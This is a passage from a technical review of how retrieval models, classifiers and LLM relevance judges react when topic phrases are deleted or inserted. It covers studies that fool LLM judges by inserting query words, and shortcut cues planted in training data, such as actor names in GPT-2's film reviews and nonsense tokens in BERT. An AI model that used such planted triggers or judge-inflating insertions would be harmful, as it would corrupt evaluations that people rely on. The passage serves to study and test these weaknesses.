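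Many of those violations may be correct, since the passage with fewer query terms may answer the question better. When MacAvaney and colleagues compared passages of different relevance but with the same number of each query term, T5 averaged +0.41 in favour of the more relevant passage, while BM25 averaged −0.03. Similarly, Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, found that DistilBERT followed none of the nine axioms they tested on a collection of web documents, yet beat a traditional ranking method by 40%. They took this as a sign that the axioms may not suit large collections, not that the ranker was faulty.

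The third row comes closer to inverted sensitivity. Another model generated likely search queries for each passage, and the team appended them to the passage. BM25's scores usually rose, so the added queries must often have contained words from the real query. T5's scores fell, most of all for relevant passages, where the average was −0.63. Removing the added queries would therefore clearly raise the score in at least 63% of those passages. The overall average for EPIC was not statistically significant.

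This is the most frequent reversal in the study, but it does not show that T5 treated the topic words as evidence against relevance. The strange form of the addition, a row of search queries at the end of a passage, may have mattered more than its vocabulary. T5 was very sensitive to disorder, and shuffling the words of a passage gave an average of −0.72. Adding a fluent sentence from an irrelevant passage raised T5's scores.

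The last row is also a deletion test, but the deleted words have little to do with any topic. On average, BERT's scores rose for passages that people had judged irrelevant or merely topical (+0.34) and fell for relevant ones (−0.26), while EPIC's fell for both. If a classifier responds to deletion in general as BERT did, an experimenter who deletes topic phrases from irrelevant passages could mistake that response for inverted sensitivity.

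### One more query term, and a lower score

van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, ran a cleaner test of added terms. They used TAS-B, a small neural ranker, with 100 queries from MS MARCO and the 100 highest-ranked passages for each. They appended a term from the query $K$ times, followed by the filler word "a", and compared the result with the same passage plus $K+1$ copies of the term. The two texts have the same length, and by TFC1 the one with the extra copy should score higher.

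With $K=1$, the version with the query term scored lower than the version with "a" in about 8% of pairs. The share grew with repetition and levelled off at about 39% around $K=10$. Equivalently, replacing the query term with "a" raised the relevance score in these pairs, which makes them the most direct violations of TFC1 among these studies.

The 39% is much less informative than the 8%. By the tenth copy, adding another barely changes the score, so a tiny disturbance can determine whether it rises or falls, and van Marken and Petcu counted every decrease, however small. They also warned that such repetitive passages probably lie outside the ranker's training data. At low $K$, the rate for ordinary query terms could be higher than 8%, because the experiment used queries and terms that an earlier study had selected for their large average effect on the score.

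They also considered replacing every occurrence of the query term in the original passage with "a", which is closer to ordinary deletion. But the chosen terms appeared in only about 10% of the passages, so most pairs would have been identical, and they dropped the test as unreliable.

*Explainable Information Retrieval*, a survey by Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment that found the usual effect, a lower score after deletion. Qiao and colleagues removed words one at a time from documents and scored the documents with a BERT ranker. The score depended on a few words in each document, often exact matches with the query, and removing those words often lowered it sharply. Because the researchers identified the important words by the size of the change in score, the experiment shows little about how often removing a query term raised the score.

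### Retrievers that score the answer lower

A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors and scores each document by how well its vector matches the query's. It can search millions of documents quickly because it computes their vectors in advance. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested six versions of such systems on documents they assembled from Wikipedia sentences, with 250 queries for each test.

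One test compared two versions of a document that differed only in their opening sentence. Both opening sentences named the subject of the query, but only one contained the answer. For the query "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one sentence named the town's French twin and the other named the region where Leonessa lies. Most of the retrievers scored the version with the answer higher on average. Contriever, which had learned from unlabelled text, scored it lower, so replacing the sentence that made the document relevant raised Contriever's average score.

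This is a reversal for a feature that plainly counts towards relevance, although it comes from replacing a whole sentence rather than deleting a phrase. Contriever had learned to match pieces of text from the same document, so Fayyaz and colleagues thought it had never learned to recognise the information requested in a query. If so, the answer itself may not have lowered the score. The substitute sentence may have matched the query's wording better.

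The same study found that retrievers gave higher scores to documents that repeated the subject's name, spelled it as the query did, put the important sentence first or were short. To combine these effects, the team built short documents that repeated the name but lacked the answer, and compared them with longer ones that had the answer among unrelated sentences. Even the best retrievers gave the document with the answer the higher score less than 10% of the time.

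Shorter documents tend to score higher, so deleting a sentence that contains a topic phrase could raise the score just by shortening the document. When Fayyaz and colleagues cut everything after the sentence with the answer, the score rose on average. They also cite Usuha and colleagues (2024), who found that adding a relevant sentence to a document can lower its rank.

### Query words and LLM relevance judges

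Evaluating a search system requires relevance labels for many passages, and researchers increasingly use language models to produce them. The task resembles abstract screening. A prompt gives the model a query, a passage and a scale, usually from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and the model returns a label.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared nine models with human judges. The judges labelled 33% of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled 53% relevant and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, against 69% for those it correctly rejected.

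That difference is only a correlation, so the team inserted query words into passages that were certainly irrelevant. For each of 53 queries, they made a nonsensical passage from 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, then inserted the whole query at a random position. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. Scattering the query's words or using either of two more detailed prompts reduced the effect. In real passages that both people and the model had judged irrelevant, the insertions produced wrong labels more often, but usually only a label of 1. GPT-4o was much more resistant than GPT-4, especially with the random passages.

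*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) repeated this kind of test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B and found that query words in unrelated text had little or no effect. However, both models often gave high ratings to relevant passages with irrelevant sentences added, and did not reliably lower those ratings as the share of irrelevant text grew. This conflicts with LNC1 but fits the wording of many scales, which assign a high label to a passage that contains a clear answer.

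### Meaning against matching words

Inserting a query into a passage adds words that both match the query and describe its topic. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated matching from topic with three kinds of added sentence. For the query "do goldfish grow", one sentence gave the answer without the query's words, calling the fish "orange cyprinids". Another listed "goldfish" and "grow" as examples of words grouped together in a text. The third was the query itself. The team tested four small open models, putting each sentence at the start of passages that both people and the model had labelled irrelevant.

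The answer without matching words usually earned a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. The list of words changed Gemma 3 4B's labels about as much as the real answer did, while Qwen3 8B still mostly gave 0s. With the query alone, Gemma gave most passages a 3, even though the query contained no answer. Mistral 7B and Qwen were fairly resistant to the query. Sensitivity to topic words differs widely even among models of similar size.

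All four models overrated passages more often than they underrated them. On the 2019 test passages, with only two labels, 37.8% of Gemma's ratings were too high and 3.7% were too low. Llama 3.2 3B was the most balanced, with 18.8% too high and 11.1% too low.

Yu and colleagues also found that a model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether its judgment would stay the same. They asked models which of two passages was more relevant, then swapped the order of the passages. Depending on the model and the test set, the choice changed in 24% to 45% of pairs. In about 75% of those pairs, the model gave more than 0.95 probability to both contradictory answers. High confidence before a deletion therefore does not rule out an unstable label.

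### Shorter passages, lower labels

For the length test, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a shorter and a longer version of each passage with the same meaning. All four models tended to give the shorter versions lower labels than the originals. The longer versions got higher labels when the original's label was low, but could get lower ones when it was high.

The second result may partly reflect how the team chose the passages. They sampled passages by the label the model had first given, and an extreme label that is partly due to chance tends to become less extreme when the model labels the passage again, regardless of any change in length. That would not explain why summaries consistently scored lower. But a summary can leave out a detail that answers the query, and Gemini itself checked whether its rewrites had preserved the meaning. A preference for longer text is plausible,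 but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate it from the effect of lost information.

Cutting text from a document tends to raise a dense retriever's score but lower an LLM judge's label. When MacAvaney and colleagues held query terms or relevance constant, they found that length had little effect on most rankers.

### Can the same model reward and penalise a term?

The results for LLM judges seem to conflict with the virus paper example, where deleting topic phrases raised the rating. A judge that gives too much credit for topic words should lower its rating when they are removed. A judge that marks down short passages should lower it further, although the medical study's placeholders kept the length nearly constant.

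They do not rule it out either. In the tests with query words, the original passages were irrelevant and had, or should have had, the lowest label, 0. An insertion test hides inversions in such passages because of the same floor that can create apparent ones in a deletion test. Even if a topic word had counted strongly against relevance in some of the passages, the label would have stayed at 0.

Within a single text, insertion and deletion are exact opposites. If $r$ is a passage without the phrase and $r + t$ the same passage with it, then

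$$s(r) - s(r + t) = -\big(s(r + t) - s(r)\big)$$

Removing the query from one of Alaofi's random passages would therefore change GPT-4's label from 3 back to what it was before. But this measures the phrase's effect only in that passage and at that position. A real abstract about the virus may name it in the title and again in the results, and contain many other signs of the topic. Because a term's effect can depend on the words around it, the same phrase may greatly raise a random passage's relevance score but leave the abstract's score unchanged, or even lower it.

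Experiments on rankers show that the sign can vary in this way. TAS-B gave a higher score to the passage with one more query term in about 92% of pairs at $K=1$, and a lower or equal score in the rest. MacAvaney and colleagues also replaced entire passages with the query. EPIC's score then clearly rose for 1,321 of the 2,501 relevant passages and clearly fell for 1,129. The average effect was only +0.08, although almost no result was neutral. The replacement also removes everything else in the passage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the query's words. But it shows that an average can hide large effects in both directions.

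A strong average reward for a term is therefore compatible with occasional inversions. Suppose that deleting a topic phrase lowers a judge's log-odds of relevance by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between abstracts. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the share that are positive is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{0.4}\right) \approx 0.11$$

In 100 abstracts, an experimenter would find about 11 where deleting the phrase raised the score, and could write a case report using only those, even though the judge over-rewarded the phrase in most of the others.

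## Experiments in which the shortcut is known

An experimenter who deletes a topic phrase usually has to guess what else the classifier relies on. Planting a cue in the training data can avoid this guesswork. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with film reviews. They arbitrarily chose one "Good" and one "Bad" actor, put the Good actor's name in some positive reviews and the Bad actor's in some negative ones, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to label reviews as positive or negative. Only about 70 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3%) contained a planted name.

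They then tested the model on roughly 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions: with its original actor, with the Good actor and with the Bad actor. Their accuracy figures, averaged over four training runs, give the share of reviews that the model labelled positive:

| Reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 66.6% | 30.1% | 12.6% |

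Replacing the Good actor with the original one lowers the share labelled positive in both rows, and replacing the Bad actor raises it. So removing a known spurious cue can raise or lower a score, depending on which class the cue was associated with in training.

The effect of the review's own content is more relevant to topic phrases. Whichever actor the reviews named, the model labelled a larger share of the positive reviews positive than of the negative ones. The gap was 54 percentage points with the original actors, 42 with the Bad actor and 30 with the Good actor, so the planted names weakened the content's influence on the label but did not reverse it. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with a misleading actor, so the content no longer visibly influenced the label in those reviews. Even that result means that deleting genuine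 content has no effect, not that it raises the score.

The rows compare different reviews, not the same review with and without its praise, so the averages could hide a few reversals. But if shortcut learning were enough to make genuine evidence count in the wrong direction, these results should have shown some sign of it.

### Why a shortcut usually cancels out of a topic deletion

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derived a formula for what a known cue adds to a score. Let $f^*(x)$ be the probability of the label given only the content that bears on it, and let $s$ be the value of the cue, such as which actor a review names. Their formula for the classifier's log-odds is

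$$\log\frac{p(x,s)}{1-p(x,s)} = \log\frac{f^*(x)}{1-f^*(x)} + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{label 1})}{P(s \mid \text{label 0})}$$

The probabilities in $\lambda$ come from the training data. A cue adds a positive constant to the log-odds if it is more common in texts with label 1, and a negative constant if it is more common in texts with label 0. The formula follows from Bayes' rule under two main assumptions: the classifier has learned the training distribution exactly, and the cue and the relevant content are independent among texts with the same label.

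In one experiment, models classified short biographies as describing either an attorney or a paralegal. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. For the label "paralegal", $\lambda$ is therefore $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or +2.94, for a woman and −2.94 for a man. If the rest of the biography fits both jobs equally well, the predicted probability of "paralegal" should be 0.95 for a woman and 0.05 for a man.

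Matton and colleagues used the formula to study edits that change the cue, but it also has a consequence for topic phrases. Suppose an experimenter deletes a topic phrase $t$ and leaves the cue alone. The deletion effect in log-odds is then

$$\Delta = \left[\log\frac{f^*(x \setminus t)}{1-f^*(x \setminus t)} + \lambda(s)\right] - \left[\log\frac{f^*(x)}{1-f^*(x)} + \lambda(s)\right]$$

and $\lambda(s)$ cancels. Under these assumptions, a shortcut elsewhere in the text cannot turn a fall into a rise.

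A shortcut can make the effect of deleting a topic phrase hard to see in the probabilities. Suppose the deletion reduces the log-odds from the content alone from 2 to 1. A classifier without the shortcut lowers its probability from 0.88 to 0.73. If the classifier uses the shortcut and the same text contains a cue that adds 2.94 to the log-odds, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.981. Someone looking at probabilities might conclude that the model ignores the topic, although the log-odds fall by 1 in both cases.

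### Averaging over edited texts

Matton and colleagues edited texts to remove shortcuts from models they could not or did not want to retrain. For each text, they made one version for every possible value of the cue, ran the classifier on all the versions and averaged the predictions. The cue in the original text no longer affects the result, because every text's predictions are averaged over the same set of values.

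They tried this on six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Besides the biographies, they used solutions to maths problems, each followed by a sentence in which someone thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect or is unsure. They fine-tuned models on data in which the cue usually agreed with the label and tested them on data in which it usually disagreed. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, using only a prompt.

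The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random example of the target class above a random example of the other class. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

| Task and method | Text as given | Cue removed | Average over edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned | 0.077 | 0.662 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.378 | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
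| Maths, prompted | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.609 | |
| Occupation, prompted | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.792 | |

The fine-tuned rows are for models trained only to predict the label. They ranked the original texts worse than guessing would, but removing the cue made their rankings useful, so they had also learned something about the content. With the cue removed, their rankings of biographies were as good as those of models trained on balanced data, but their rankings of maths texts were clearly worse. The maths result suggests that a constant added to the log-odds only roughly describes what those models learned.

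The prompted maths result matters for literature screening because nobody had trained these models on the planted correlation. The prompt required both the reasoning and the final answer to be right, but the models mostly followed the stated opinion. This makes it quite plausible that, as Dawood and colleagues suspect, a prompted model relies on irrelevant cues despite a clear rule. But the maths result does not support the further claim that such reliance causes the relevance score to rise when someone deletes a topic phrase.

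The maths task also shows that a neutral-sounding replacement may not be neutral. In the fine-tuning data, "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" followed 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones. Its $\lambda$ was therefore +2.94, the same as for "I think this solution is correct". Replacing an unfavourable opinion with the unsure one should raise the log-odds by 5.89, half from removing the unfavourable opinion and half from adding the unsure one.

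The results fit this. Giving every text the unsure sentence produced a reasonable ranking (0.673), since a constant shift leaves the order unchanged. But the probabilities were badly off, with an average calibration error of 0.451, compared with 0.155 when averaging over all three opinions. A placeholder in a deletion test could shift a score in the same way if something like it was more common in one class of the training data.

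### How a planted name reaches the output

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and an MLP processes each position separately. Eshuijs and colleagues wanted to know which of these components carried the effect of the actors' names.

One experiment ran the model on positive reviews with the Bad actor's name and on the same reviews with a random name of the same length. It then repeated the first run, replacing one component's output with that component's output from the second. If this changed the difference between the logits for "positive" and "negative", the component was part of the shortcut.

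A few attention heads in the later layers had most of the direct effect, and head 2 in layer 11 had the largest. This head attended more to the planted names than to random ones and pushed the output directly towards a label. The information about the name came mainly from MLPs, especially the one in the first layer.

As a check, they took reviews with a random name and inserted only the activity of this pathway from the run with the Bad actor:

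| Reviews | Accuracy with random name | With random name and inserted activity | With Bad actor's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 72.1% | 63.5% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% |

The pathway reproduced 57% of the name's effect in positive reviews and 69% in negative ones. Eshuijs and colleagues also reported that switching off heads related to the shortcut greatly reduced its effect but barely affected the rest of the classification.

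They describe these heads as making premature decisions, because the heads push towards a label based on the name instead of the whole review. This resembles the constant in Matton and colleagues' formula, which also adds the cue's contribution regardless of the content. The resemblance does not prove that the two contributions are independent, and GPT-2 is much smaller than the models people now use for screening.

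If a topic phrase lowered a relevance score by itself, the same kind of experiment should find a component that responds to the phrase and pushes the classifier towards "irrelevant". If deleting the phrase instead raised the score because the classifier is generally unstable, replacing the activity at the phrase's position should have no consistent effect across abstracts.

### Saliency methods disagree about the same word

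Looking for a shortcut takes fewer resources with a saliency method, which scores each word in a text by its importance to the prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a test of whether such methods can be trusted, using a planted cue. The researchers added two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", to BERT's vocabulary and inserted them into some of the short film reviews used for training. The order of the two words determined a review's label if it contained both, but a review with only one kept its original label.

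BERT learned the rule. It reached 100% accuracy on test reviews that contained the pair, while a model trained on the original reviews could only guess. The researchers therefore knew which two words mattered and could check how often each method put them at the top of its ranking:

| Saliency method | Share of top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Length of the gradient (Gradient L2) | 1.00 |
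| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 |

Single-word shortcuts were easy to find, but the two-word shortcut was not. Even the choice of masking token in LIME sometimes made a noticeable difference. In a separate example with an ordinary sentiment classifier, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, another gave it the lowest, and the other two ranked it in the middle.

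The most accurate method in the table, gradient length, is of little use for inverted sensitivity. A length cannot be negative, so the method can show that a word is important but not whether it raises or lowers the score. Gradient × input has a sign, but it was the least accurate of the four. These figures apply to one model and one kind of shortcut, and Filippova and Ebert warn that a method that works for one model may fail for another.

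The planted pair also shows that deleting a word can have different effects in different texts, even when the word's role is known exactly. The training label for "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" was negative. Without "zeroa", the label would have been positive, so deleting the word should raise the positive score. In an unfavourable review with the two words in the opposite order, deleting "zeroa" should lower it. The average effect could therefore be near zero even though the individual effects are strong, as with phrases that only some sentences negate.

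### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Planted cues are clear but artificial. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tried to find and verify shortcuts that classifiers had picked up from ordinary training data. Their main test was natural language inference, with BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Discovery.** GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
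2. **Statistical validation.** The code runs on a sample of 5,000 training examples. A pattern goes on only if it is significantly associated with a label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and if the association holds up in examples set aside for checking. Very common patterns and poor predictors drop out.
3. **Reliance screen.** The researchers look at examples in which the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. They check whether the classifier predicts the associated label there more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
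4. **Verified edits.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without knowing what it should be. The researchers then compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after.

For MNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to ten patterns. All ten passed the reliance screen, and the edits confirmed nine of them on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Five of the ten show the range:

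| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean change after removal (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolute terms, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
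| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern in the last row has the strongest association with its label, but the test did not detect an effect. Ravuru and Srivastava took this as a sign that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 edited pairs, against 421 for negation, though the average effects were almost the same. By their own calculation, it had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

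Each effect size is an upper bound on what a single pattern contributes, because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns in an example at once. The edits were fairly reliable. A human reviewer checked 100 and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern.

### The sign rule in UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a confirmed shortcut only if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant. If the probability rises instead, they flag the pattern and exclude it, even if the rise is significant.

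This makes sense because they are testing whether a classifier uses a particular correlation, such as the one between negation and contradiction. If it does, removing the negation should make it less likely to predict contradiction. A rise is evidence against that hypothesis and may mean that the edit changed something else. They also use the confirmed patterns to build balanced data for retraining, and a pattern that works in the wrong direction would be a bad guide.

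A detector built this way would discard the cases that a search for inverted sensitivity is meant to find. In the earlier example, M is a virus's name and E is an expression typical of experiments on the causes of tumours. M is positively associated with relevance overall (odds ratio 1.9), but negatively associated with it once the classifier takes E into account. In a large collection with the same proportions, M would pass the statistical validation as a sign of relevance.

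M would also pass the reliance screen. The best predictor for that collection labels a paper relevant whenever it contains E. It would wrongly label as relevant 10 of the 28 irrelevant papers that contain M but only 1 of the 25 that do not, because M and E tend to occur together. Removing M would still raise the score, so the sign rule would exclude it. A user who looked only at the list of confirmed shortcuts would never learn that the virus's name lowers the classifier's relevance score.

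None of the ten MNLI patterns had a positive average effect, and neither did any of the ten that the procedure found in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. These results do not show that inverted sensitivity is rare, because the procedure looks for patterns that should not matter and keeps those that are associated with a label. Nobody chose a set of words that should matter and recorded how many had an effect with the wrong sign.

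While checking a standard way of retraining BERT's output layer on balanced data, Ravuru and Srivastava found that it sometimes reversed the signs of the coefficients on their shortcut features. One training run reversed four signs and reached 51.5% accuracy on MNLI, a second reversed one and reached 72.1%, and a third reversed none and reached 79.7%. RoBERTa had no reversals. A coefficient is not the same as the effect of deleting a term, and three runs are very few. But the runs differed only in their random seed, so the sign of a feature's weight can depend on chance in training as well as on the data.

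### Edits that preserve the label

Edits must keep the correct label, which also limits what UNMASK can reveal about topic phrases. If the name of the virus is deleted from an abstract, a careful reader may no longer be able to call the paper relevant, and the second language model should then reject the edit. If GPT-4o instead describes the virus in other words, the edited abstract is still relevant and the correct deletion effect is zero.

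The results for sentiment classification may have the same explanation. The procedure found that words such as "excellent", "superb" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the labels of film reviews, but removing them changed the classifier's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested on two collections counted as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect.

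That is a good reason not to call the words spurious, but it does not explain why removing them had so little effect. A good classifier's score should change a lot when "excellent" is deleted and nothing replaces it. The effect was probably small because the edited reviews still had to be favourable, so other words expressed the praise. A near-zero effect under this kind of edit therefore does not mean that a plain deletion would leave the score unchanged.

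In CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. Many people would count insults towards toxicity. If so, the procedure labelled a genuine feature as a shortcut, and the classifier responded to its removal in the expected direction. The statistics and edits can show that a classifier depends on a feature, but someone still has to decide whether the labelling rule justifies that dependence.

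### When a shortcut does predict a rise

Removing a spurious cue for relevance should lower the relevance score. A shortcut should make the score rise when a topic phrase is removed only if one of the assumptions behind the cancellation fails.

In the simplest case, the topic phrase is itself the cue. Suppose it appears in 30% of the relevant training papers and 60% of the irrelevant ones, independently of the other features within each class. Its presence adds $\log(0.3/0.6)$, or −0.69, to the log-odds of relevance, and its absence adds $\log(0.7/0.4)$, or +0.56. Deleting it should therefore raise the log-odds by 1.25 in every abstract that contains it. Unlike a suppressor variable, such a phrase is more common in irrelevant papers.

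Deleting words can also activate a cue that depends on the words that remain. In one pattern that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed on both models, a premise and hypothesis sharing more than 40% of their distinct words is associated with entailment. If a premise has ten distinct words and a hypothesis has six, four of which also appear in the premise, they share 4 of 12 words, or 33%. Deleting three words that appear only in the premise raises the overlap to 4 of 9, or 44%, which could raise the probability of entailment even if those words were essential to the meaning.

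A screening model that responds to word overlap between an abstract and a question could behave the same way. If the question uses the abbreviation "MMTV" and one sentence of the abstract uses the virus's full name, deleting the full name increases the proportion of words the two texts share, so the score may rise even though the deleted phrase names the topic. Deleting other words that are not in the question should have a similar effect, so the rise would not be specific to topic terms.

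Third, the cue may work only in combination with the phrase, like "zeroa" and "onea". A classifier might have learned that the virus's name together with the vocabulary of mouse genetics indicates an irrelevant paper, although neither does so alone. Deleting the name would then raise the score only in abstracts with that vocabulary, and replacing the vocabulary should remove the rise.

In Dawood and colleagues' Paper 26, masking unrelated words also raised the rating. If a shortcut was responsible, it was probably a cue that masking almost any word could introduce, most likely the placeholder that replaces the word.

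## How to test a classifier for inverted sensitivity

To find out whether a rise in the relevance score is related to the topic, an experimenter must also delete comparable phrases unrelated to the topic, and must predict beforehand which way each score should move.

Predicting which way a score should move before running a test is an established practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a set of methods adapted from software testing that includes directional expectation tests. In these tests, a tester makes a change that should move the output one way and counts how often it moves the other way. For example, the paper describes adding sentences such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and counting a failure if the sentiment score became more positive by over 0.1. Google's commercial service failed 34.6% of the time, Amazon's 5.0% and Microsoft's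 0.8%. Those services date from 2019 and 2020, so the rates are out of date, but the method also suits newer systems. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to prompted language models.

These failure rates have no matched control. In a separate test, adding random web links and user names changed 13.4% of Google's predictions and 24.8% of Amazon's. The two tests count failures differently, so one rate can't be subtracted from the other. Still, meaningless additions changed Amazon's predictions often enough to account for all its directional failures, while Google's 34.6% is harder to explain that way.

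### Write down the expected directions first

The labelling rule determines which phrases to test. If the topic is mouse mammary tumour virus (MMTV) and breast cancer, the list would include the virus's full name, its abbreviation and the names of its genes. An abbreviation and its full form should count as one phrase, because either can stand in for the other.

Two people who know the rule should then read the abstracts and record, for each phrase, whether removing every mention should lower the score, leave it unchanged or raise it. They should also be able to answer "cannot tell". A phrase can provide evidence of inverted sensitivity only if both people say that removing it should lower the score.

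Experimenters have to predict how each deletion will change the score before anyone runs the model, because almost any result can be plausibly explained afterwards. They could explain a rise by saying that the deleted phrase was part of a negative finding, or an unchanged score by saying that the rest of the abstract made up for the loss. Before the run, they should also choose the control phrases, the statistical test and the smallest change that will count as a rise.

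### Record the log-odds of every class

A prompted model can answer with a letter, such as A for relevant, B for somewhat relevant and C for irrelevant, and the experimenter can record the probability of each letter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used this format to test whether a model associates men with being professors and women with being nurses. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and changed the gendered words. Changing a biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But most biographies were far from the decision boundary, so changing the gender altered the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would have missed almost all of this effect.

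Yang and colleagues also used measures of the distance between the probabilities before and after an edit. These detected small effects well, but they don't show whether a probability rose or fell, so a test for inverted sensitivity needs the signed change.

With three classes, it is worth recording both the log-odds of "relevant" and the log-odds that the paper is at least somewhat relevant. If deleting the topic terms raises the first score and lowers the second, the cause is probably competition between the classes.

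The number of runs depends on how the model answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that when a model answers immediately, its token probabilities remove the randomness of sampling, so one run per text is enough. When it reasons before answering, or when its developer does not disclose the probabilities, the experimenter has to run each text several times. If $r$ of $K$ answers are "relevant", a usable estimate of the log-odds is

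$$\log\frac{r + 0.5}{K - r + 0.5}$$

Adding one half to each count keeps the estimate finite when all the answers agree. With 20 runs, the estimate cannot exceed 3.7, so it cannot capture changes in very confident predictions.

Adding abstracts usually helps more than adding runs. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong answers and questions of evenly spread difficulty, a second run reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and four runs halve it. No number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer every time whether that answer's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. In another of his examples, this rounding triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

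### Remove each phrase in four ways

Every way of removing a phrase also does something else to the text. Take the invented sentence "We searched for MMTV in 42 tumours":

| Method | Result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | "We searched for in 42 tumours" | Broken grammar, shorter text |
| Mask | "We searched for ____ in 42 tumours" | Foreign symbol |
| Neutral substitute | "We searched for the agent in 42 tumours" | The new word has associations of its own |
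| Fluent rewrite | "We examined 42 tumours" | Other words change too |

If the score rises only with the mask, the mask is probably the cause. If it rises with all four edits, the loss of the phrase is a better explanation, since they all remove it.

A language model can write the fluent versions, but like infilling, it can put the topic back in other words, so someone has to check its output. As in UNMASK, a line of code can confirm that the phrase has been removed, but not that its meaning has.

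*When More Becomes Less* (2026), a study of repeated words, started with thirty copies of a word. The researchers cut the block to three copies, deleted it, or filled its space with random nouns, related words or copies of an unrelated word. Comparing these conditions separates the effects of the word, its meaning, the amount of repetition and the length of the text. Repetition had a large effect. In one setting, the probability that ModernBERT-base, an encoder, gave the word peaked at 0.668 after three copies and was 0.372 after thirty. When an abstract names its virus many times, it is therefore worth testing the classifier with some of the mentions removed as well as with all of them removed.

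### Pair every topic deletion with a control

For each topic phrase, the experimenter chooses a control phrase from the same abstract that is unrelated to the topic. The control phrase should have about the same number of tokens, occur about as often and appear in a similar position, because a phrase in the title may matter more than one in the last sentence. The experimenter then removes the control phrase in the same four ways.

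Yang and colleagues show why the test needs a control edit. They gave a small version of DeepSeek-R1 919 diagnostic questions in which the patient's gender should not have mattered. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence, which altered about as many tokens, changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, though the 14.9% alone would have looked like a serious bias. A larger version of the model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That difference of 1.4 percentage points was significant, but much smaller than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

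The size of the control edit also matters, because a control that is too small can make an ordinary reaction to changed text look specific to the edit being tested. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in medical cases, and 14% when they changed 60%. Adding exclamations and words like "really" to a case reversed the 70-billion-parameter model's answers 10 percentage points more often than adding one irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a paraphrase of matching size.

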